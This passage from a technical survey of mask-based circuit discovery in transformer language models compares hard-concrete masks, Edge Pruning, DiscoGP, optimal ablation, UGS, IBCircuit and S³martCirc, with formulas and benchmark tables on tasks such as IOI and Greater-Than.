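| $u$ | $L$ | $s$ | Stretched | $m$ |
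|---|---|---|---|---|
| 0.05 | −2.94 | 0.012 | −0.086 | 0 |
| 0.60 | 0.41 | 0.648 | 0.677 | 0.677 |
| 0.90 | 2.20 | 0.964 | 1.057 | 1 |

The expected count needs the probability that $m$ is above 0. Undoing the operations one after the other gives

$$m > 0 \iff s > \frac{-\gamma}{\zeta-\gamma} \iff \frac{L+\log\alpha}{\beta} > \log\frac{-\gamma}{\zeta} \iff L > \beta\log\frac{-\gamma}{\zeta} - \log\alpha$$

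The probability that $L$ exceeds a number $c$ is $\sigma(-c)$, so

$$P(m > 0) = \sigma\!\left(\log\alpha - \beta\log\frac{-\gamma}{\zeta}\right)$$

With the standard values, $\log(0.1/1.1)$ is −2.398, and two thirds of that is −1.599, so a candidate with $\log\alpha = 0$ stays with probability $\sigma(1.599) \approx 0.83$. "Stays" means only that the mask is above 0. The mask is exactly 0 in about 17% of draws and exactly 1 in another 17%. In the remaining 66%, it is between 0 and 1, and the candidate is only partly present.

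Adding up these probabilities gives the expected number of candidates kept, and the objective becomes

$$\min_{\alpha}\ \mathbb{E}\left[D_{\text{KL}}(p_G\,\|\,p_m)\right] + \lambda\sum_i \sigma\!\left(\log\alpha_i - \beta\log\frac{-\gamma}{\zeta}\right)$$

where the average now runs over prompts and over draws of the mask. The noise also solves a problem that EAP has with KL divergence, whose slope is zero when nothing has been removed. Random masks move the model away from that point, so the slope becomes informative. The optimiser can also reverse a decision, at least in principle. In practice, a candidate whose $\log\alpha$ has fallen to −6 is present in only about 1% of draws, so it gets little chance to prove useful.

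When training ends, Haider and colleagues keep every candidate for which $P(m>0)$ is above one half, which means a $\log\alpha$ above about −1.6.

### The straight-through estimator

Hard-concrete training mostly evaluates models in which many candidates are partly present, while the final circuit contains each candidate entirely or not at all. Yu, Fu and colleagues (2026), in *SafeSeek*, avoid this mismatch between training and use with a straight-through estimator. They compute a continuous value $m = \sigma(z)$ from a learnable number $z$ and round it at a threshold such as 0.5 to get $\hat{m}$, which is 0 or 1. The forward pass uses $\hat{m}$. The backward pass treats the rounding step as if its slope were 1, so the gradient flows to $m$. One expression does both:

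$$m_{\text{STE}} = m + \text{sg}(\hat{m} - m)$$

The stop-gradient operator sg returns its input unchanged, but its output counts as a constant when the gradient is computed. If $m$ is 0.7, the forward value is $0.7 + (1 - 0.7) = 1$, and the gradient is that of $m$.

Every training step then runs a real candidate circuit. Strictly speaking, though, the gradient is wrong, because the true slope of a rounding step is zero almost everywhere and the estimator substitutes a convenient nonzero value. Hard concrete gives correct gradients, but for models with partly removed components.

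### From probing to circuits

Researchers used masks on language models before they used them to find circuits in the present sense. In 2021, Cao, Sanh and Rush introduced subnetwork probing, a method for finding a small part of a model that retains linguistic information. It learns a mask that still lets a linear probe, a simple classifier applied to the model's hidden states, extract that information. In 2022, a year before ACDC and EAP, De Cao and colleagues used differentiable masks to find sparse interventions (*Sparse Interventions in Language Models with Differentiable Masking*).

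Conmy and colleagues adapted subnetwork probing to find circuits. They removed the probe, trained the mask to minimise the KL divergence from the full model, and replaced masked activations with corrupted ones instead of zeros. The candidates for the circuit were nodes, such as attention heads and MLP blocks.

They then compared it with ACDC on how well each method separated the edges of reference circuits from all other edges. ACDC did better on IOI, on Greater-Than and on a small transformer that reverses lists. On the induction task, among circuits of more than 20 edges, ACDC's were slightly more faithful. However, scoring by edges favors ACDC over a method that can only keep or drop whole nodes. The comparison did not include EAP, which did not exist yet.

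### Edge Pruning

In 2024, Bhaskar, Wettig and colleagues, in *Finding Transformer Circuits with Edge Pruning*, put the masks on the edges. If $y_j$ and $y'_j$ are the clean and corrupted outputs of node $j$, the input of node $i$ is

$$a_i = \sum_{j}\left(m_{ji}\,y_j + (1-m_{ji})\,y'_j\right)$$

where $j$ runs over all earlier nodes. This conflicts with the shared residual stream. With edge masks, one head may need the clean output of an earlier head while its neighbour needs the corrupted one, so no single sum serves both. Bhaskar and colleagues therefore rebuilt the model with a separated residual stream, a list that stores each earlier output individually. Every node forms its own mixture from the list. In GPT-2 Small, the list has grown to 157 vectors per token position by the end: the embedding, 144 heads and 12 MLP blocks. The corrupted run needs as many again.

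Instead of a fixed $\lambda$, the group set a target for the share of edges to remove. With $t$ for the target and $s$ for the current share, the penalty is

$$\lambda_1(t-s) + \lambda_2(t-s)^2$$

Training adjusts the masks to lower the loss and $\lambda_1$ and $\lambda_2$ to raise it, so the pressure to shrink the circuit grows as long as the circuit is too large. The target sparsity rose from zero over the first 2,500 of 3,000 training steps. Runs tended to settle slightly below the target, so the group sometimes set it above 1, which no circuit can reach, to encourage very small circuits.

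Training edge masks alone produced circuits that were too large. The group added a mask for each node and multiplied it into all the node's outgoing edges, which lets the optimiser remove many edges at once.

The main test used IOI sentences from 30 templates, with corrupted activations as replacement values. The table gives the KL divergence on separate test prompts and, in brackets, the search time on one H100 GPU. Each circuit leaves out about 96.6% of the edges.

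| Prompts used in the search | ACDC | EAP | Edge Pruning |
|---|---|---|---|
| 200 | 0.92 (18,783 s) | 3.47 (21 s) | 0.25 (2,756 s) |
| 400 | 0.88 (40,759 s) | 3.66 (43 s) | 0.22 (2,931 s) |
| 100,000 | Not run | 3.78 (12,260 s) | 0.20 (3,042 s) |

Bhaskar and colleagues report a divergence of 0.69 for a random choice between the two names, so both baselines did worse than guessing. Edge Pruning takes hardly any longer with more prompts because the number of training steps stays the same. In another comparison on this task, Edge Pruning matched ACDC's faithfulness with 2.65 times fewer edges.

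The advantage was much smaller on easier tasks. The three methods were about equally faithful for larger circuits on IOI with a single template, and on a task where the model must choose "he" or "she" to match a name. The group suspects that local or linear estimates are good enough for these tasks. The comparison also used plain EAP rather than EAP-IG, which had done better in Hanna and colleagues' tests.

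Greater faithfulness did not always mean closer agreement with circuits found earlier by hand. The group measured how well each method separated the components of those manual circuits from the rest, on a scale where 1 is perfect and 0.5 is chance. Edge Pruning scored 0.83 on IOI and ACDC 0.81, but on Greater-Than ACDC scored 0.96 and Edge Pruning 0.92. Edge Pruning also recovered the exact circuits in two small transformers, using zero as the replacement value. The correct circuits were known in these cases because the Tracr compiler had built the transformers from known programs.

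The group then applied the method to CodeLlama-13B, a code-writing model with 13 billion parameters and 3,872,820 edges. The task was to evaluate logical expressions such as "(not False) and False". One search used prompts with an instruction, and another used prompts with three solved examples.

| | Edges | Accuracy with instruction | Accuracy with examples |
|---|---|---|---|
| Full model | 3,872,820 | 82.00% | 89.25% |
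| Circuit from instruction prompts | 1,041 | 79.25% | 74.50% |
| Circuit from example prompts | 1,464 | 75.75% | 87.25% |
| Edges in both circuits | 653 | 72.50% | 68.25% |

Two random circuits of these sizes would share less than one edge on average, so the overlap of 653 edges is good evidence that the model uses partly the same mechanism for both kinds of prompt. The accuracies slightly overstate how closely the circuits match the model. The instruction circuit gave the same answer as the full model on only 90% of the instruction prompts, so it answered some prompts correctly that the model got wrong. Each search took about 35 hours on 32 H100 GPUs, and the group had no ACDC or EAP results at this scale for comparison.

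### Masking weights as well as edges

An edge mask leaves the inside of each component intact, even though a single attention head may do several unrelated jobs. *Functional Faithfulness in the Wild* (Yu, Niu and colleagues, 2024) presents DiscoGP, which learns masks for both the edges and every weight outside the embedding layers, about 85 million weights in GPT-2 Small. DiscoGP adds random noise to the mask values and rounds them to 0 or 1, using a straight-through estimator for the gradient. It replaces whatever is masked out with zero.

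The loss has three parts. One rewards the circuit for giving a high probability to the full model's answer. Another rewards the remainder of the model, with the circuit taken out, for spreading its probability evenly over the possible answers. The last penalises the share of weights and edges kept. On IOI, where guessing gets half the answers right, the results were:

| Method | Weights kept | Edges kept | Accuracy of circuit | Accuracy of remainder |
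|---|---|---|---|---|
| Subnetwork probing | 1.87% | 100% | 98.4% | 50.0% |
| ACDC | 100% | 2.45% | 51.6% | 50.6% |
| DiscoGP, edges only | 100% | 2.97% | 100% | 57.5% |
| DiscoGP, both | 1.79% | 2.03% | 100% | 49.2% |

In this comparison, subnetwork probing masks individual weights. It removed 98% of the weights but no edges, because a component stays connected as long as any of its weights remains.

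ACDC did poorly because it chose its edges with corrupted activations in place of the others, whereas the test set those others to zero. Yu and colleagues defend the stricter test by noting that on IOI, the activations that edges carry in the clean and corrupted runs had an average cosine similarity of 0.996, where 1 means the same direction. An edge that patching has "removed" therefore still carries nearly everything it did before. But a matched prompt is meant to change only the decisive information, so that the circuit has to explain only that. The table shows that ACDC's circuit needs the background activity of the rest of the model, not that ACDC picked the wrong edges for the choice between the names.

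### Blocks, heads and neurons in one search

In December 2025, Haider and colleagues went back to masking nodes, but of several sizes at once. They learn masks for whole attention and MLP blocks, single heads and single neurons. If a block's mask ends at 0, so do the masks of everything inside it. This takes 55,465 trainable parameters in GPT-2 Small. They use corrupted activations as replacement values, and their loss combines the KL divergence, the hard-concrete penalty and a term that rewards a clear margin between the right and wrong answers.

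A masked node sends the same mixture to every later component, so the method needs only an ordinary residual stream. The search needed 6.3 GB of GPU memory, against 33.4 GB for Edge Pruning and 17.6 GB for DiscoGP. EAP needed 72.8 GB, but only because it loaded the whole dataset as one batch. The search took 350 seconds, compared with 2,756 for Edge Pruning and 21 for EAP. The method also ran on Llama 3.1-8B using one 40 GB GPU.

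The comparison on GPT-2 Small did not include ACDC. For the methods that search edges, a head counts as removed only if it has lost its connections.

| Task | Measure | EAP | Edge Pruning | DiscoGP | Multi-granular |
|---|---|---|---|---|---|
| IOI | KL divergence | 2.447 | 0.169 | 6.687 | 0.466 |
| | Heads removed | 19% | 43% | 59% | 76% |
| Pronouns | KL divergence | 0.148 | 0.070 | 5.090 | 0.337 |
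| | Heads removed | 26% | 72% | 14% | 78% |
| Greater-Than | KL divergence | 0.086 | 0.044 | 2.812 | 0.048 |
| | Heads removed | 22% | 75% | 71% | 94% |

Greater-Than was the only task where the extra compression barely reduced faithfulness. There the method kept nine heads and was about as faithful as Edge Pruning. On the pronoun task, its divergence was nearly five times that of Edge Pruning and more than twice that of EAP. In the IOI circuit, it removed half of the MLP blocks and 74% of the neurons in the first MLP layer, where EAP and Edge Pruning had removed none. However, it cannot be used to determine which of the surviving nodes exchange information.

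### Shrinking the search first

Bhaskar and colleagues suggested running a fast method such as EAP before Edge Pruning. Gu, Nair and colleagues (2025) did this in *Discovering Transformer Circuits via a Hybrid Attribution and Pruning Framework*. EAP scores all edges and masks those with very low scores, and the scores also set the starting values of $\log\alpha$. Edge Pruning then trains the mask as usual, with corrupted activations as replacement values.

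On IOI in GPT-2 Small, with about 94% of edges removed, the hybrid took 1,579 seconds, 46% less than the 2,921 seconds for Edge Pruning alone. Their divergences were nearly equal, at 0.188 and 0.190. EAP alone took 4 seconds, but its circuit had a logit difference of 3.13, against 3.42 for the hybrid and 3.48 for Edge Pruning, and it lost some of the four S-Inhibition Heads. The hybrid kept all four because its EAP stage removed only edges with very low scores. Gu and colleagues tested one task in one model and did not tune the cut-off, so it is still unknown how much a search can safely discard in advance. They did not test ACDC.

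Nodes can also be pruned before edges. When Haider and colleagues pruned edges inside their finished IOI circuit, the share of edges removed rose from 93.4% to 97.1%, and the divergence barely changed. This second stage needed only 1.3 GB of extra memory because few nodes were left.

### Unsettled masks, seeds and penalties

Hard-concrete masks often end near 0 or 1, but nothing forces them to, so rounding can change them substantially. For example, a candidate with $\log\alpha = -1.5$ has a 0.52 probability of being present, so the rule of Haider and colleagues keeps it with a mask of 1. Yet its median mask value during training was 0.014, which means the model had mostly run almost without it. Rounding can also wrongly remove a part that the model was using at half strength.

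Bhaskar and colleagues set the rounding threshold from the learned masks, so that the share of masks rounded to 1 equals the average mask value. If the average is 0.03, they keep the top 3%. The thresholds usually fell between 0.2 and 0.8. Rounding this way preserves the circuit's intended size but may reduce its faithfulness, and only a keep-only test on the rounded circuit shows by how much. The divergences in the tables above come from such tests.

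The random seed affects which edges end up in the circuit but has little effect on the circuit's quality. Bhaskar and colleagues repeated three searches with 12 seeds each. On IOI, the divergence always lay between about 0.26 and 0.31. For most pairs of circuits, the shared edges made up 50–70% of all edges that appeared in either circuit, and on the pronoun task they made up less than 50%. At 60%, two circuits of 1,000 edges have 750 in common. Redundancy would produce this variation, because an OR gate needs only one of its inputs and chance can decide which one the search keeps. Searches over coarser components, such as whole heads, may be more stable. Haider and colleagues ran five seeds on IOI in Llama 3.2-1B and found that nearly the same heads survived each time.

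Users of these methods also have to choose the penalty. Haider and colleagues weight it against the rest of the loss on a scale from 0 to 1. Accuracy stayed stable up to a weight of 0.975 in GPT-2 and about 0.85 in Llama 3.2-1B, and then collapsed. The limit was similar across tasks, so a few trial runs per model may be enough to find it. Edge Pruning has more settings, including separate targets for nodes and edges. On the Tracr program that reverses lists, Bhaskar and colleagues at first penalised either too little or too much, and solved this by training for 6,000 steps.

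### A new solution or the model's own

The most serious objection to learned masks is that they may create a new circuit instead of finding an existing one. A mask cannot change the weights, but choosing which ones to keep is a powerful way to program a network. Research on the strong lottery ticket hypothesis has found that large networks with random, untrained weights contain subnetworks that perform a task well. Haider and colleagues warn that pruning a language model could produce a new solution in the same way.

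Conmy and colleagues found signs of this when they ran their methods on reset networks, which had lost what they learned about the induction task in training. All methods did much better on the trained network, so they respond to what the model has learned. But subnetwork probing could also lower the divergence on a reset network when it used zeros as replacement values, and to some extent when it used corrupted activations. The gradient-based head scores (HISP) had the same problem with zeros. Conmy and colleagues concluded that both methods are somewhat more prone than ACDC to finding circuits that do not exist.

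The risk should grow with the number of candidates, so it should be greatest for DiscoGP's weight masks. Yu and colleagues compared its circuits for two grammatical tasks that use similar sentences, one testing the number of a reflexive pronoun and the other its gender. The circuits shared 18% of their edges but under 1% of their weights. They conjecture that weights store information specific to each task, while edges guide how the model carries it out. But the overlap would be just as low if a great many different weight masks could solve either task. Running the search twice on the same task with different seeds would help distinguish these explanations.

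DiscoGP's loss makes the mask even more likely to produce a new solution instead of the model's own. The loss keeps falling as the circuit assigns more probability to the model's answer, even after that probability exceeds the model's. In Haider and colleagues' comparison, DiscoGP's IOI circuit had a logit difference of 8.75, compared with 3.62 for Edge Pruning's. Training on the KL divergence between the model's and the circuit's predictions over the whole vocabulary removes this incentive.

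Haider and colleagues answer the objection by arguing that a corrupted activation actively pushes the model towards the wrong answer, so the circuit has to contain the components that tell the two prompts apart. The results from the reset networks partly support this, since corrupted activations reduced the problem there but did not remove it. Their own IOI circuit is also a reason for caution. It contains no attention heads in layer 8 of GPT-2 Small, where the manual analysis found two of the four S-Inhibition Heads, yet it still ranks the correct name above the wrong one on 95.8% of prompts. The two heads in layer 7 may be enough, or other components may do a job in the circuit that they do not do in the model, and the accuracy cannot distinguish between these explanations.

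Checking that the model fails without the circuit is a weak test of the circuit. DiscoGP trains its mask so that the remainder of the model fails, and on IOI the remainder's accuracy is 49.2%. But removing ACDC's circuit leaves an accuracy of 50.6%, even though that circuit cannot do the task on its own in the same test. A failing remainder shows that the circuit contains something the model needs, which is true of many sets of edges.

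Bhaskar and colleagues ran a more direct check by removing each edge of a finished circuit twice, once from the circuit and once from the full model, and comparing the damage. On all four tasks, every edge in the circuit that mattered to the model also mattered to the circuit, and the two effects were almost proportional. Some edges mattered only in the circuit, possibly because the model has backups that the circuit lacks. The check covers only edges that the mask kept, so it cannot reveal a mechanism that the mask left out. Bhaskar and colleagues acknowledge that even a perfectly faithful circuit can misrepresent the model's computation, and they advise testing any conclusion from a circuit on the full model.

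## Learning replacement values, noise or roles along with the mask

The masks in the previous section determine which candidates stay in the circuit, but the researcher decides in advance what replaces the others. Along with a mask, optimal ablation learns the replacement values, IBCircuit learns how much noise to mix into each component's output, and S³martCirc learns a role for each component.

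### Optimal ablation

*Optimal ablation for interpretability* (Li and Janson, 2024) distinguishes two kinds of damage that removing a component can do. Deletion is the loss of the component's information. Spoofing happens when the replacement value carries wrong information, or clashes with the other activations and puts the model in a state that never occurred in training. Suppose a head's output determines whether the model answers "Mary" or "John". Without that information, the best the model can do is give each name a probability of 0.5. But if the replacement value comes from a prompt where the answer is "John", the model will confidently answer "John" even when "Mary" is right. Only the damage from deletion reflects how much the model needs the component's information.

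Li and Janson therefore replace a component's output with the constant that does the least harm. If $p_G(x)$ is the full model's output distribution on prompt $x$, and $p_a(x)$ is the distribution when the component's output is fixed at $a$, the optimal constant is

$$a^* = \arg\min_a\ \mathbb{E}_x\left[D_{\text{KL}}\left(p_G(x)\,\|\,p_a(x)\right)\right]$$

As an invented example, let a head output 1 on half of the prompts and 3 on the other half. The rest of the model squares this number and subtracts 5 to get the logit difference between "Mary" and "John", which is therefore −4 or 4. The replacement values then compare as follows:

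| Replacement value | Logit difference | Average KL divergence |
|---|---|---|
| Zero | −5 | 2.42 |
| Output on a random prompt (1 or 3) | −4 or 4 | 1.93 |
| Mean (2) | −1 | 0.72 |
| Optimal constant ($\sqrt{5} \approx 2.24$) | 0 | 0.60 |

The optimal constant makes the two names equally likely, so the 0.60 comes from deletion alone. The mean adds 0.12 because it shifts every answer towards "John", and zero adds 1.81 because it shifts every answer much further. The mean would be optimal if the output depended linearly on the head and the loss were a squared error, but the rest of a transformer is far from linear.

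The optimal constant $a^*$ never gives a higher expected loss than zero, the mean or the activation from an independently drawn prompt. The expected loss of a random replacement value is an average of the losses of constants, and an average cannot be lower than the minimum. All these values remove everything the component's output revealed about the prompt, so any damage beyond that of $a^*$ must be spoofing. The argument does not cover activations from a matched corrupted prompt, which shares most of its words with the clean prompt and so still carries information about it. Using $a^*$ also does not always eliminate spoofing, because every value a head can take may favor some answer.

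Li and Janson ablated each attention head and MLP block of GPT-2 Small separately on the indirect object identification (IOI) task. For the median component, optimal ablation did 11% as much damage as zero ablation, 18% as much as substituting the activation from a random prompt, 33% as much as substituting the mean activation, and 89% as much as substituting the activation from a matched corrupted prompt. Optimal ablation also came closest to ranking the components as corrupted prompts do, with a rank correlation of 0.91, against 0.83 for mean ablation and 0.59 for zero ablation.

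Its practical advantage is that it doesn't need matched prompts, which cannot be written for some behaviours. For example, "Paris is not a city in the country of" has one more word than "Paris is a city in the country of", so every token after "not" is shifted by one position, and copying activations across would mix up unrelated words.

### Uniform gradient sampling

The best constants for a circuit depend on which edges are missing, so ACDC would have to retrain them after every trial removal. Li and Janson instead train the constants and the mask together, using a search procedure they call uniform gradient sampling (UGS). Each edge has a learnable probability $\theta$ of belonging to the circuit. A training step works as follows:

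1. For each edge, draw a mask value $m$. With probability $\theta(1-\theta)$, it is a random number between 0 and 1. Otherwise it is exactly 0 or exactly 1, with odds that depend on $\theta$.
2. Run the model with these masks and compute the KL divergence from the full model.
3. Adjust $\theta$ for the edges whose masks were strictly between 0 and 1, using the slope of the divergence with respect to $m$, plus a penalty on the size of the circuit.
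4. Adjust the replacement constants, but only through edges whose masks were exactly 0. Otherwise the constants would adapt to being mixed with the real activation.

The uniform draw matters because the slopes between 0 and 1 add up to the exact effect of restoring the edge. With $L(m)$ for the divergence when all other masks are fixed,

$$\int_0^1 \frac{dL}{dm}\,dm = L(1) - L(0)$$

The slope at a uniformly random point is therefore correct on average, whereas EAP uses only the slope at $m = 1$. The random-point result is exact if only one edge at a time is partly present. UGS saves compute by letting several edges be partly present at once, on the assumption that they barely affect each other. In UGS, a quarter of the draws are partial at $\theta = 0.5$, and this share shrinks as $\theta$ approaches 0 or 1. For hard concrete, 66% are partial at its midpoint. Almost all edges ended close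 to 0 or 1 with UGS, while hard concrete left many undecided after 10,000 batches.

Li and Janson tested UGS on IOI and Greater-Than with four replacement values. With each value, UGS found more faithful circuits on both tasks than ACDC, EAP and a hard-concrete mask at every size tested. With corrupted activations on IOI, it found a circuit of 385 edges with a divergence of 0.220. The smallest ACDC circuit of similar faithfulness had about twice as many edges. Their hard-concrete baseline did at least as well as the original Edge Pruning code, so it was a fair comparison.

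Independent tests of UGS are less favourable. *MIB* (2025), a benchmark for interpretability methods, measures how far circuits of various sizes depart from the full model's preference for the correct answer, with 0 as the best score. The benchmark uses corrupted activations, so it tests the search procedure and not the learned constants. *Correcting Gradient-Based Circuit Localization via Interaction-Aware Backpropagation* (2025) reports scores of 0.03 for both UGS and EAP-IG on IOI in GPT-2. In Qwen-2.5, UGS scored 0.03 on IOI and 0.20 on a multiple-choice task, while EAP-IG scored 0.02 and 0.08. UGS also needs too much memory to run larger models on an 80 GB GPU, even with one prompt at a time.

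### IBCircuit

Bian, Niu and colleagues (2025), in *IBCircuit*, mix each component's output with random noise instead of a fixed replacement value:

$$\tilde{h}_i = m_i h_i + (1-m_i)\,\varepsilon_i, \qquad \varepsilon_i \sim \mathcal{N}(\mu_i, \sigma_i^2)$$

The noise $\varepsilon_i$ follows a normal distribution with the same mean $\mu_i$ and variance $\sigma_i^2$ as the component's activations over the current batch of prompts. The optimiser learns only the mask value $m_i$, which sets the amount of noise.

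The objective comes from the information bottleneck, a principle for compressing data while keeping what is needed to predict a target. It uses mutual information $I$, which measures how much knowing one quantity reduces uncertainty about another. For the model's output $Y$, the circuit $\mathcal{C}$ and the full model $\mathcal{G}$, the aim is

$$\min\ -I(Y;\mathcal{C}) + \beta\, I(\mathcal{G};\mathcal{C})$$

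The first term rewards a circuit that is informative about the output. The second penalises the information that passes into the circuit from the full model, with a weight $\beta$. Neither can be computed exactly for a language model, so Bian and colleagues minimise an upper bound on this objective. The first term becomes the familiar KL divergence between the outputs of the full and the noisy model. The second becomes a cost for each activation, which measures how far its noisy version departs from pure noise:

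$$-\ln(1-m_i) + \frac{(1-m_i)^2-1}{2} + \frac{m_i^2\,(h_i-\mu_i)^2}{2\sigma_i^2}$$

The first two terms penalize reducing the noise. Their sum is zero when $m_i = 0$ and grows without limit as $m_i$ approaches 1. The last term adds a larger penalty when the activation on this prompt is far from its average, because the mixture then carries more information about the prompt. Averaged over prompts, $(h_i-\mu_i)^2$ equals $\sigma_i^2$, and the penalty simplifies to $-\ln(1-m_i) - m_i + m_i^2$. This is 0.015 at $m_i = 0.1$, 0.44 at 0.5 and 2.2 at 0.9, so a component has to reduce the divergence considerably to stay almost free of noise. (Bian and colleagues' compact formula for the sum over components takes the logarithm of a negative number, so anyone implementing the method should add up the individual penalties.) After training, the researcher keeps the $k$ components with the highest mask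 values, for a chosen size $k$.

The search needs no corrupted prompts because the noise statistics come from ordinary prompts and the training target is the model's own output. This saves work but changes which components count as part of the circuit. Like mean ablation over ordinary IOI sentences, the noise preserves any signal that all the prompts share, such as the repetition of a name, so a component that supplies only this signal can be removed without worsening the match to the model's output. The noise also destroys incidental differences between prompts, such as their sentence templates, that a matched prompt would have preserved, so the circuit may need extra components to carry that information.

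Bian and colleagues did use corrupted prompts to evaluate the finished circuits in GPT-2 Small. When they searched over attention heads, IBCircuit matched the manual IOI circuit better than ACDC, subnetwork probing and attribution patching did. On Greater-Than, ACDC matched the manual circuit better than IBCircuit did, and its circuits were also more faithful below about 70 nodes. Bian and colleagues suggest that Greater-Than is harder to learn because it has many correct answers. But when they searched over edges, IBCircuit beat ACDC and EAP on both tasks, so the number of correct answers cannot be the whole explanation. In the edge search, the divergence on Greater-Than stayed below 0.15 even for very small sets of edges.

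Bian and colleagues also tried the method on IOI in GPT-2 XL, which has 1.5 billion parameters and about 2.2 million edges. With 30,000 to 70,000 edges, the method's circuits had a higher logit difference than EAP's. They treat a higher logit difference as better, but a circuit's logit difference can exceed the full model's, so the KL results are more informative. None of the comparisons included Edge Pruning or UGS.

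They replaced parts of the method one at a time on Greater-Than to see which part helps. Replacing the information cost with the usual penalty on the number of nodes made circuits clearly worse, except below 20 nodes. Replacing the noise gates with hard-concrete masks gave valid years a higher probability in circuits below about 45 nodes but made larger circuits worse. The information cost therefore seems to contribute more than the form of the gate, although they tested this on only one task in one small model.

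### S³martCirc

Researchers normally find a circuit first and then work out what its parts do. *S³martCirc* (Zheng, He and colleagues, 2027) does both in the same optimisation. Each candidate node, either an attention head or a single MLP neuron, has three learnable coefficients, one for each possible role: unimportant ($c_u$), "passthrough" ($c_p$), where the node passes information on largely unchanged, and "functional" ($c_f$), where it transforms the information. A node belongs to the circuit if $c_p + c_f > c_u$.

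The discovery stage looks for nodes that matter, using the loss

$$\alpha\, D_{\text{KL}}(p_G\,\|\,p_m) - (1-\alpha)\ln p_m(y)$$

where $p_m$ is the output with the unimportant nodes masked and $y$ is the correct answer. The first part rewards agreement with the full model and the second rewards being right. A further penalty keeps the circuit small, pushes each coefficient towards 0 or 1, and makes the three add up to 1.

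The classification stage assigns the roles. It computes the cosine similarity between every pair of token positions, once for the node's input and once for its output. With $S_{\text{in}}$ and $S_{\text{out}}$ for these two tables of similarities, the change is

$$\text{FI} = \frac{\|S_{\text{in}} - S_{\text{out}}\|}{\|S_{\text{in}}\|}$$

where $\|\cdot\|$ is the square root of the sum of squared entries. If there are two tokens, and their similarity falls from 0.8 to 0.2, FI is 0.6/0.8 = 0.75. The stage then minimises $-c_f\,\text{FI} - c_p/\text{FI}$ for each node in the circuit. At 0.75, a unit of $c_f$ earns 0.75 and a unit of $c_p$ earns 1.33, so the node counts as passthrough. The boundary lies at FI = 1.

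This measure works better for heads than for neurons. A neuron outputs a single number per token, and cosine similarity ignores the number's size, so the similarity between two tokens is 1 if the signs agree and −1 if they differ. A neuron that is positive on every token therefore gets the same output table no matter how much its value varies.

Training starts with a warm-up that uses only the discovery stage, because roles are meaningless while the coefficients are still random. After that, several classification steps follow each discovery step. On IOI in GPT-2, the results stopped improving at about six classification steps per discovery step.

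Zheng and colleagues tested the method on IOI and on completing three-letter acronyms, such as adding the "A" after "The Three Letter Acronym (TL". The discovery stage keeps the circuit and masks the rest, but they scored the finished circuits by masking only the circuit and measuring how much accuracy the model lost. These scores therefore cannot be ranked against the keep-only results above. All methods searched the same nodes, so they adapted Edge Pruning to mask nodes instead of edges. The table gives the mean and spread over three runs. A dash means the method found no connected circuit, and an asterisk marks a single run.

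| Model | Method | Acronym: nodes | Acronym: accuracy lost (%) | IOI: nodes | IOI: accuracy lost (%) |
|---|---|---|---|---|---|
| GPT-2 | Activation patching | 35.0 ± 4.3 | 54.7 ± 38.3 | 39.3 ± 10.4 | 70.7 ± 25.9 |
| | Attribution patching | 37.3 ± 2.1 | 0.2 ± 0.2 | 48.0 ± 2.2 | 12.7 ± 8.0 |
| | With integrated gradients | 49.7 ± 11.4 | 2.0 ± 1.1 | 38.0 ± 5.1 | 0.2 ± 0.2 |
| | IBCircuit | – | – | – | – |
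| | Edge Pruning (on nodes) | 32.3 ± 38.0 | 0.0 | 38.3 ± 33.8 | 0.0 |
| | Random nodes | 60.3 ± 7.8 | 0.0 | 77.3 ± 3.4 | 0.0 |
| | S³martCirc | 60.3 ± 7.9 | 97.5 ± 1.1 | 76.0 ± 5.7 | 96.0 ± 2.9 |
| Llama 3.2 1B | Activation patching | – | – | 13.0 ± 2.0 | 59.2 ± 41.9 |
| | Attribution patching | – | – | 71.7 ± 2.1 | 1.5 ± 0.4 |
| | With integrated gradients | 54.7 ± 2.6 | 2.2 ± 0.2 | 47.7 ± 3.3 | 5.7 ± 3.7 |
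| | IBCircuit | 29.7 ± 12.7 | 0.0 | 7.3 ± 0.9 | 0.0 |
| | Edge Pruning (on nodes) | 70.7 ± 3.1 | 0.0 | 70.7 ± 3.1 | 0.0 |
| | Random nodes | 60.0 ± 9.9 | 0.0 | 62.3 ± 6.2 | 0.0 |
| | S³martCirc | 47.3 ± 2.1 | 57.3 ± 3.4 | 35.0 ± 3.7 | 69.0 ± 42.4 |
| Qwen 3 1.7B | Activation patching* | 32 | 100 | 12 | 33 |
| | Attribution patching | 64.3 ± 3.3 | 0.2 ± 0.2 | 29.0 ± 3.6 | 0.5 ± 0.4 |
| | With integrated gradients | 32.3 ± 8.3 | 0.2 ± 0.2 | 35.0 ± 5.4 | 0.3 ± 0.5 |
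| | IBCircuit | 14.7 ± 0.9 | 0.0 | – | – |
| | Edge Pruning (on nodes) | 46.0 ± 4.2 | 0.0 | 46.0 ± 4.2 | 0.0 |
| | Random nodes | 52.7 ± 9.7 | 0.0 | 48.0 ± 7.0 | 0.0 |
| | S³martCirc | 12.0 ± 1.6 | 100.0 ± 0.0 | 16.3 ± 4.5 | 100.0 ± 0.0 |

S³martCirc performed best or tied for best in every test, but its margins over activation patching are uncertain. On GPT-2, its circuits were nearly twice as large as those from activation patching. On Llama's IOI task, its mean accuracy loss of 69.0, with a spread of 42.4, implies that two runs removed almost all the accuracy and the third only about 9%. Activation patching averaged 59.2 with 13 nodes, compared with 35 for S³martCirc, and also had one failed run. On Qwen's acronym task the two methods tied, although activation patching needed 32 nodes and took about 47 hours, compared with 16 minutes for S³martCirc.

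The results for the other mask methods probably reflect the adaptation more than the methods themselves. Removing the nodes Edge Pruning selected did no more harm than removing random ones, although the original version finds faithful IOI circuits in GPT-2. Its results for Llama and Qwen are also identical to the last digit on both tasks. IBCircuit found no connected circuit in GPT-2, where Bian and colleagues had tested it successfully.

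Zheng and colleagues also changed the training order. On GPT-2, the accuracy lost with the full method was 96% on IOI and 97.5% on acronyms. Without the warm-up, these figures fell to about 67% and 66%. Finishing classification before discovery gave about 88% and 42%, and the reverse order gave only 4.3% on acronyms. They conclude that the two stages have to inform each other. However, they did not test a variant without roles, which would have shown most directly whether roles help. They also list all 60 epochs as warm-up for acronyms in GPT-2. Taken literally, this means the best acronym result for that model involved no classification steps, though it may be a misprint.

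There is little evidence that the roles are correct. On acronyms in GPT-2, the method recovered four of the eight heads in the manual circuit. Two received the expected role, and the manual analysis had found either role possible for the other two. On IOI, Zheng and colleagues classify Name Mover Heads as functional, although Wang and colleagues describe them as copying a name to the output, which sounds more like passing information on.

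### More freedom for the optimiser

Learning a mask alone can produce a circuit that works differently from the model. Each additional learned quantity gives the optimiser another way to raise its score without finding the model's own mechanism. The size of this risk depends on what the quantity can change.

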